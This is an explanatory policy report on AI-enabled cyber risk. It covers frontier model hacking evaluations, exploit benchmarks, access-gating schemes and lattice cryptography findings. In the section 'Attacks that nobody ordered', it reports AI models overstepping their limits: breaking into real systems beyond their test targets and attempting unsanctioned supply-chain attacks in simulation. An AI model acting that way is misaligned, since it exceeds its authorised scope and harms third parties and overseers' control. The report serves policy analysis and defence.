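# Strategic and operational risks from AI in cybersecurity, and how policy should weigh them

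## What is the difference between strategic and operational cyber risk?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter, block or destroy them. Artificial intelligence, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, now helps both attackers and defenders. These models can look for mistakes in program code, for example, or write a fraudulent email in fluent Polish. This gives governments two different worries. A few very capable models may find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and ordinary fraud and break-ins may become cheaper to commit.

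### How an ordinary intrusion runs

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. It sorts what attackers do under 15 goals, ordered from gathering information to doing damage. Real intrusions roughly follow this order, though they skip some steps and repeat others. The victim in this example is an invented company with 400 staff that makes kitchen equipment.

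The attacker starts with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target before or during an attack. The firm's website names the finance director, a job advert mentions the accounting software, and a professional networking site shows who joined last month. The attacker may also scan the firm's internet-facing machines to see what they run. As MITRE points out, this information helps the attacker decide how to get in and what to go after once inside. The attacker then prepares, for example by registering a web address one letter away from the firm's own.

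The attacker then needs to get into the firm's systems. One common route is phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up credentials or opening a way into a system. The new employee receives an email that seems to come from the IT department, follows the link and types a password into the lookalike page. Another route doesn't require staff to make a mistake that day. If the firm's remote-access server has a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could use) and the attacker has a working exploit (a program or method that uses the flaw), the attacker can get in directly.

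Software makers fix vulnerabilities by issuing software changes called patches. A patch protects a user only once installed, and at a firm like this one somebody has to test it and find an evening when the server can go down. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Jiwon Lim writes in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis, that attackers now start scanning for a newly announced vulnerability within minutes. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, so even a firm that installs every patch immediately has none for it. Attackers prize zero-days for that reason, but they don't need one if they have found an unpatched server.

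Once inside, the attacker may run malware (malicious software). Security products detect known malware by its code or behaviour, so attackers change the program until the products no longer detect it, which is called malware modification. Many intruders use no malware because a stolen password lets them log in as an employee.

A new employee's laptop is seldom worth much by itself. The attacker makes sure their access will survive a restart, looks for more passwords and higher permissions, and moves from machine to machine towards the finance system and the backups, which security staff call lateral movement. Defenders can make this harder by dividing the network into compartments. Lim recommends doing so because each step in a chain of exploits gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker. Finally, the attacker steals the customer records, or encrypts the firm's files and demands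 payment for the key, an attack known as ransomware.

A scam, which deceives the victim into handing over money or valuables, can skip nearly all of this. If an attacker phones the finance director, convincingly imitates the chief executive's voice and asks for an urgent transfer, the firm may send the money itself. Phishing and scams often arrive in the same inbox, and sometimes in the same message, but they need separate names because phishing opens a way into a system while a scam ends in a payment, and different defences stop them.

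Throughout the sequence, an attacker needs only one usable vulnerability, while defenders have to secure every system and entry point. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes this basic difficulty for defenders as an asymmetry.

### The AI models involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and newer models may overtake it within months. Developers sell access to most frontier models to anyone who pays, with safeguards intended to make the models refuse dangerous requests.

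A gated model is a model, or a less restricted version of one, available only to vetted users. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic judged its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities too great for general release. According to CSIS, the company offered it to a select group of companies through its Project Glasswing programme.

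Open-weight models are at the other extreme. A model's weights are the learned numerical parameters that encode its capabilities (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. A thief who copied a gated model's weights could likewise run and alter it, and the developer could not take it back. Participants in the Federation's discussions therefore treated weight theft as a geopolitical problem as well as a problem for the company.

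Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. It is easy to confuse with use, but a gang may write all its emails with a chatbot and earn exactly what it earned before, in which case the chatbot has provided no uplift.

### Two kinds of risk and six categories

Strategic risk here means a risk that depends on who holds decisive capability, or on whether defence as a whole keeps pace, and that could harm a whole state or sector. Operational risk is the risk that AI makes everyday attacks on particular victims cheaper, faster or more convincing.

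Two of the six categories that matter for policy are strategic, and one of these is access to gated models. If a single model can find serious flaws in software that half the world runs, it matters a great deal which companies, agencies and governments have it, and which criminals or rival states get something similar and when. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic’s Mythos moment* (2026) likewise argues for treating such models less as consumer products and more as strategic assets.

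The other is the race to patch. For the kitchen-equipment maker, installing a patch is routine maintenance. Across a whole economy, the risk depends on patch capacity, the rate at which people can check reported flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but patch capacity stays the same, known but unpatched flaws will accumulate for everyone, however diligent any one firm may be. There is reason to expect some such gap. The National Academies note that AI can shorten the time needed to do reconnaissance, find vulnerabilities and deceive staff, whereas installing patches takes coordination between teams and care not to break working systems.

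The operational categories are phishing, scams, reconnaissance and malware modification. All four were routine long before language models existed, and AI mostly saves the attacker labour or skill. It can draft a message, imitate a voice, sort through public information about a target or rewrite code. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

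Readers from defence or banking will know these words in other senses. Military writers distinguish three levels of conflict: tactical (single engagements), operational (the campaigns that link them) and strategic (the purposes of the whole war). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) follows that usage when it describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed at the tactical level and more slowly at the other two. What the military calls tactical is therefore mostly what this report calls operational. Sulmeyer (2026) also uses the military sense in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writing that cyber weapons have long been called "strategic" but that attackers have almost always used them tactically, a pattern he expects AI to change.

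Banks use the term "operational risk" differently. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application*, part of the international rules on bank capital, defines it as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It expressly excludes strategic risk. The definition classifies losses in a single bank's accounts by their cause, regardless of who the attacker was. If a foreign state used a zero-day to shut down a country's payment system, each bank would record its own losses as operational, even though the event would be a clear case of strategic risk as this report uses the term.

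### How the two kinds compare

The NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out six levels of severity, which the agency and the police have used since 2018. People who worry about strategic risk have roughly the top two categories in mind, while the everyday attacks of operational risk mostly fall in the bottom three. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, means sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers lead the response. Category 6 includes an attack on one individual, and the local police force leads the response. The scale can't sort risks into strategic and operational by itself, because it ranks only severity and ignores the method and any use of AI.

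| | Strategic risk | Operational risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Rare, with few precedents for the worst cases | Constant |
| Size of a single loss | Potentially very large, across a state or sector | Usually small for the economy, sometimes ruinous for the victim |
| Who the victim is | A country, a sector, or everyone who runs a certain program | A particular person, firm or public body |
| How well the harm is recorded | Poorly; estimates rest on tests, scenarios and a handful of cases | Better, through police, bank and insurance records, but with many gaps |
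| Who can act on it | Governments, AI developers, makers of widely used software | Victims themselves, banks, email and telephone companies, police |

Official counts support the row on frequency, if read with care. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, records three "highly significant" incidents in the first three months of 2026, the first of that grade since the 2021/22 financial year. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's NCSC received 1,727 reports in the year to August 2025, of which 429 needed the agency's support and 204 counted as nationally significant. The nationally significant share is high, at nearly half of the supported cases, largely because the NCSC handles the more serious incidents, while lesser cases go to the police and many victims of small frauds tell nobody.

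Strategic risk has produced little past harm to count, and measuring what the models could do instead is not easy either. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change. Operational losses do occur and are often recorded, but the records rarely show whether AI played a part. In discussing how investigators identify attackers, CSIS raises the possibility that nobody can tell an AI-written phishing email from one written by a person. If so, even a complete register of phishing losses would not show how much AI added to them.

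Responsibility for acting on cyber risk is divided most clearly after an attack. The Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC* tells English councils to expect central government, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency to be involved in a category 2 or 3 incident. For categories 4 to 6, the NCSC typically passes the details to the National Crime Agency, which hands the case to a regional crime unit or a local force. Prevention is divided in a similar way. The kitchen-equipment maker can require a second proof of identity at login, train its staff to ring back before they transfer money, and install patches promptly. It can't control access to a gated model or write patches for somebody else's software.

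### Why the line is not sharp

States use ordinary methods. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports the NCSC's finding that even hacks linked to state-sponsored groups often exploited vulnerabilities for which the victim had not installed an available patch in time. State attacks can also be frequent. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives a rate of more than one a day. If an intelligence service gets into a ministry with a well-written phishing email, the technique is operational, and so is AI's contribution to the email, though the loss may be national.

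Criminals can also do damage on a scale that people associate with states. The law firm Slaughter and May cites an estimate that one ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer cost more than £300 million.

Small losses also add up. If scammers took £1,000 from each of a million people in a year, the total would be £1 billion, more than three times the Marks and Spencer estimate. Yet no single case would rise above category 6 or lead a minister to convene an emergency meeting.

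AI may further blur the line between operational and strategic risk by removing a limit on how many attacks one group can run. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, describes a future attacker who uses autonomous agents to attack targets across a whole sector, such as energy or finance, in parallel. Each intrusion might look like the one at the kitchen-equipment maker, but together they could stop the sector from functioning.

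A milder version has already occurred. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October edition of ATT&CK added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its list of campaigns. According to CSIS, one capable operator broke into nine government agencies using two commercially available AI products, and directed every stage personally. The AI help was operational throughout, since it sped up reconnaissance and work on exploits and involved no gated model. But the victims were a good part of a national government. In cases like this, it is sensible to classify the risk by what would have reduced it. Better passwords and prompt patching at the nine agencies would address operational risk, while deciding who may use the most capable models, or repairing all the software that governments run more quickly, would address strategic risk.

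## Could the strongest AI models make cyberattacks a threat to whole countries?

A cyberattack threatens a whole country when it does lasting damage by disabling many important systems at once, or one system that everybody depends on. Few groups have been able to try, partly because it takes skilled people to get through well-defended networks. In tests during 2026, the best AI models did much of that work by themselves. In one case, this typically cost less than $200 each time. It is harder to test whether an attacker could turn such break-ins into lasting national damage, and specialists in cyber conflict disagree.

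### Breaking into simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, runs two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", which proves that it got in. In a cyber range, which simulates a whole network, the model has to link dozens of steps across many machines, much as the intruder at the kitchen-equipment maker did.

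The gated model Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, that it estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

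The test conditions favoured Mythos Preview. The testers told it to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was poor evidence about how it would cope with the controls of a power station.

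These results were soon out of date. In May, the institute found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The research group Epoch AI points out that some early sceptics of Mythos Preview were describing an earlier version than the one released to partners in April, so they weren't necessarily wrong.

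These results were open to the objection that the targets were too easy, and the AI Security Institute has since built harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

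On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well on The Last Ones, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin adds that the models built or repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

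The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further limits. A setup error gave the model a head start by making the network less secure than its builders intended, though real networks are full of such errors and attackers look for them. There was also no security team watching, which is the bigger limitation because a real company's staff would have many chances to notice an intruder over 15 hours.

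*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. The score for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, barely changed, at 52% against 51%. Irregular judged that the model could endanger real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is in tension with the Zero Energy result, though "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations used different targets. The flat evasion score matters for national risk because anyone planning to hit a whole sector at once has to stay hidden in many networks until the attack.

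### Writing exploits

Some tests measure only the ability to write a working exploit. In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw and earns points for how far it gets, from triggering the flaw to running any command on the target. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored Mythos Preview at 57.2, GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1.

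Those scores include credit for partial progress, so they understate the gap between the models at the most dangerous level. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of 41 flaws with occasional human hints, and GPT-5.5 on two. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on the benchmark, but the benchmark's developers verified the transcripts, and the models rank in the same order on CAISI's separate scores.

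ExploitBench tests only a small part of an attack. All 41 flaws are in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in browsers such as Chrome and Edge. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw, cross a network or avoid a defender. The test also stopped being difficult within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws. If so, the lower score better indicates how models would perform against flaws that many users have yet to patch.

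ExploitGym is a broader benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), with different security protections. In the benchmark's first results, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them, or about 17%. In November OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, and 32.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The comparison with Mythos Preview is rough, because a model's score can depend on the tools and computing budget that testers give it.

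OpenAI also used its cyber model to find flaws in Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that in one run validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system identified 1,724 flaws in total and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access, using at least ten previously unknown techniques. Bot Mutiny reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same set-up.

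All 948 are local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. In the kitchen-equipment example, they would help only after the new employee had typed a password into the lookalike page. Still, an attacker who had several hundred of them, with no patches available, would find the later stages of almost any intrusion into Linux machines much easier.

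### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human involvement. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

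On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It later confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes Its First AI Model With ‘Critical’ Hacking Abilities*. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did too.

A company that grades its own product may have reasons to grade it high as well as low, because a rating that makes a model look dangerous also advertises it to security customers. OpenAI's view of both Astra models has some outside support, since Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute said its Zero Energy results were consistent with it. Those results are mainly evidence about the second condition, and they come from a simulation. The first condition concerns real critical systems, which no simulation can fully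 reproduce. Neither condition requires the model to cause any particular amount of damage, so a Critical rating describes the model's skill and doesn't predict a national disaster.

### Was skill what held attackers back?

Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad, sustained effects. Attackers struggled to predict with confidence what an operation would do, had to work through complicated rules on classified information, and couldn't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He thinks the shortage of experts was the main constraint.

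The effects of a cyberattack are harder to predict than those of ordinary weapons. An officer who orders the bombing of a bridge knows roughly what explosives do to concrete, but one who wants to switch off a region's electricity has to know how the control software is set up that week, whether engineers can run the grid by hand and which hospitals have generators. Secrecy also makes planning harder, because the few people who know about a hidden way into a foreign network may not be allowed to tell the officers planning a campaign, who then can't rely on it.

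Sulmeyer argues that agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, will affect all three limits but will mainly relieve the shortage of experts.

The test results fit this part of the argument well. Suppose a state wants to break into 200 companies in one sector, each about as hard a target as The Last Ones. At 20 expert hours each, the job would take 4,000 hours, or about two years' work for one person. An operator with 200 copies of a capable model could start every attempt at once. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the much harder Zero Energy, model usage would cost $33,600 in total. A real campaign would cost more, and many of the attempts would fail. But attacking all the companies at once would also help the state because the first break-in discovered would put the others on guard.

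The tests provide almost no evidence on the other two limits. A model completes a cyber range by taking over a simulated network, and nobody has to predict how the attack would affect a city's water supply. A more capable model also does not change who is cleared to know what. If those two limits are the main constraints, a state with unlimited expert labour could still hesitate to make a war plan depend on a cyberattack.

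How much AI helps an attacker also depends on how many experts the attacker already has. The United States, China and Russia employ many, so AI may help them only modestly with any single operation and mostly by letting them run more operations at once. Smaller states and criminal groups have far fewer experts, so AI could increase their capabilities dramatically if they can get a sufficiently capable model. Whether they can depends partly on the access rules that developers and governments set.

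### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gives a different explanation for the modest record in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that cyber operations work by subversion, secretly turning the victim's own systems against it. This creates a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect, and control over it, in which improving one tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who hurries learns less about the target and makes more mistakes. Causing a bigger effect means interfering with more systems, which takes longer and raises the chance that somebody notices or that something unplanned happens.

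Maschmeyer tested this on five major disruptive operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict and found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers after months of preparation, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches manually. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was far more destructive, but its makers lost control of it. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and some Russian businesses. American officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

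AI probably eases this trade-off for attackers. Much of the delay in a careful operation comes from learning how an unfamiliar network works, and if a model can do that in 15 hours, the attacker gains speed while giving up less control. Maschmeyer's argument would still hold at any given level of technology, but attackers would do better on every part of the trade-off than they did in 2015.

AI may not remove the trade-off altogether. The models Irregular compared got better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden, and a larger operation still gives defenders more to notice. Autonomous agents also introduce a new way to lose control, since an agent may do something its operator never asked for.

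More fundamentally, the argument concerns only how useful an operation is to the attacker. An operation can badly harm the public without serving anyone's purpose, as NotPetya did. An attacker with a careful political aim will want control and may hold back without it. An extortion gang, or a government that already expects to fall, may not care where the malware spreads. Maschmeyer's work is therefore more reassuring about deliberate coercion between states than about reckless or accidental harm.

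### Spying and war

Other scholars doubt that states want to use cyber operations this way at all. Joshua Rovner's *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) argues that most of what looks like cyber conflict is a struggle to collect, steal and exploit information. On this view, hidden access to a ministry's email is worth more than the chance to wipe its computers, because wiping them reveals the intrusion and ends the access.

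Russia's invasion of Ukraine offers some support for this view. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the ground attack, disrupting communications in Ukraine and beyond. But when Russia tried to black out Ukrainian cities that autumn, it relied mostly on missiles and drones. Russia had experienced hackers and strong reasons to use them, so its choice suggests that the unpredictable effects of cyberattacks held it back at least as much as any shortage of labour. This counts against Sulmeyer's ranking of the three limits.

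But cheap AI intrusion could weaken the case for restraint. A spy agency protects its access because access is expensive to replace. If a model can regain a foothold for a few hundred dollars, the agency gives up less by using one for sabotage. The agency could also place footholds in far more power companies and ports than it expects to use, and keep them for a crisis. Victims can't easily tell a foothold for spying from one for sabotage until somebody uses it.

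The incidents recorded so far in 2026 don't settle this question. Martin reported that in early November British officials pointed to a surge in the vulnerabilities vendors were finding, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though in its view none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so the rise is mainly evidence of operational risk.

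The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects worse. In *Cyber chief*, its chief executive warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy results, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. These judgements about the near future deserve weight because the people making them see classified reports. But there is no public record yet of a frontier model enabling an attack that crippled a country.

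### Attacks that nobody ordered

Everything so far assumes that a person decides to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that some AI models undergoing security tests in the summer of 2026 got through to real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each developed at least one of these models. In one incident, OpenAI models that were supposed to be completing a test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

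In most of the cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so better exploit-writing played little part. The immediate problem was that they went beyond their assigned targets. A more skilled model that did the same could do more harm.

The AI Security Institute then deliberately tested for this behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another AI system simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could affect a real computer. The institute asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, but the model attempted a range of unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Some were supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or a supplier that other organisations trust.

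The institute had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the results show what the model tries without them, not how often it would do so in normal use. Supply-chain attacks are still the kind to worry about at national scale, because one compromised supplier can pass the damage on to all its customers. NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to accounting software. An agent could start something similar without hostile intentions if it treated a widely used program as a convenient route to its goal.

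### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness in a common encryption method is worse than a flaw in one program because it affects every bank, ministry and telephone that relies on the method, and replacing the method takes years. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model (The Record, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). Lattice methods protect secrets with hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on these methods and are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break older methods.

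Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The other describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Such an algorithm can be a major theoretical advance without breaking a working system. Suppose *n* is 1,000, a figure chosen for illustration and not to describe the real standards. An attack that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰¹ steps, while one that needs *n* to the power log₂ *n*, a typical quasi-polynomial amount, would take about 10³⁰. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need around 30,000 years for the faster attack.

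A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

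Anthropic published its findings, which let the panel and NIST examine them within days. An intelligence service that found a practical weakness first would have strong reason to keep it secret and use it to read other countries' messages. Britain's cybersecurity agency says Anthropic's work is separate from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods that same week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

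## What does restricting access to the strongest models achieve?

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to their models' hacking skills mainly by restricting who can use the models. On the evidence so far, this gives defenders a lead of a few months over attackers who lack access. It does little to stop attackers who can manage with weaker models. It also lets a few companies, and since June the US government, choose who gets the best defensive tools.

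### How a gate works

A ransomware gang and a security tester at the kitchen-equipment maker might both ask a model for a working exploit against the firm's remote-access server. The requests could be identical, so a developer that wants to help only the tester has to find out who is asking.

OpenAI restricts access through a programme called Daybreak. When organisations apply, OpenAI asks what security work they do, which tasks they want help with and which account they will use. Individuals must prove their identity, pay for a plan and register a physical security key, a small device they need to log in. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access.

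A filter outside the model screens each request, and the model may still decline one that gets through because its developer trained it to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak has two tiers: Blue relaxes the filter, while Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to decline less often. OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login.

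| Level | Who can have it | What it provides | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with all safeguards | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, though the Astra models keep all safeguards | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on the Astra models too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | 95.0% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) |

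Blue barely changes the result because GPT-5.6 Sol declines nearly all of these requests even without the outer filter. It is useful for ordinary work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in, which the filter sometimes blocks by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

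Above Red, OpenAI approves organisations separately for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, which at first went only to a small number of customers because of concern about misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

Developers keep checking for abuse after they approve a customer. Anthropic stores prompts to its Mythos models, and the models' responses, for 30 days by default to look for abuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers can't leave such sensitive data with a supplier, so Anthropic plans to run the same checks on records in those customers' own systems. Until that is ready, some vetted security teams may keep an existing exemption from storage, which leaves Anthropic with no stored record of how those teams use the models.

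A developer can also withdraw access. OpenAI told individuals already in Daybreak to meet its hardware-key rule by 1 October 2026 or lose access. It could enforce this deadline because the models run on its own service.

### From twelve partners to a filtered public model

Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with much tighter limits. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco among the project's 12 launch partners in April 2026. Around 50 organisations in all had access to Claude Mythos Preview in the early weeks. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), including some in industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation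 had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and it estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Either the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June or the company accepted a lower standard than it had just described.

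The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. In April, outsiders couldn't use Mythos Preview at all, but now any customer can use the model behind Mythos and try for as long as they like to get past the safeguards. Much more therefore depends on how good those safeguards are.

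A third arrangement gives users no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly. Anthropic is therefore working with security companies to put Mythos inside products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar partner scheme for security products and managed services. The kitchen-equipment maker will probably never join Glasswing, but its security supplier might use a gated model on its behalf.

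### The case for a head start

Anthropic's main argument for gating is that it gives defenders a head start. In August it described Glasswing as a window in which they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, criminals could have started searching for the same flaws that day.

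How much the window helps defenders depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. Suppose it takes four months after a flaw is discovered for most users to install the patch. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, most users will have been protected for two months. If attackers get one after three months, they have a month to find the flaw while most users are still exposed. Finding 10,000 flaws is therefore only a first step. When Anthropic (2026) launched a broader security effort called the Cyber Mission in October, it conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

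The window also depends on what other developers do. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI needed less time, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out. Its GPT-5.5, released within weeks of the Mythos announcement, scored close to Mythos on cyber benchmarks, although it was far behind at the top tier of ExploitBench. But OpenAI also restricts its most permissive models, so its progress didn't give everyone the same ability, whereas an equally capable open-weight model would.

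### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most recent direct comparison is a joint assessment that the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, published in July 2026. It covers the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

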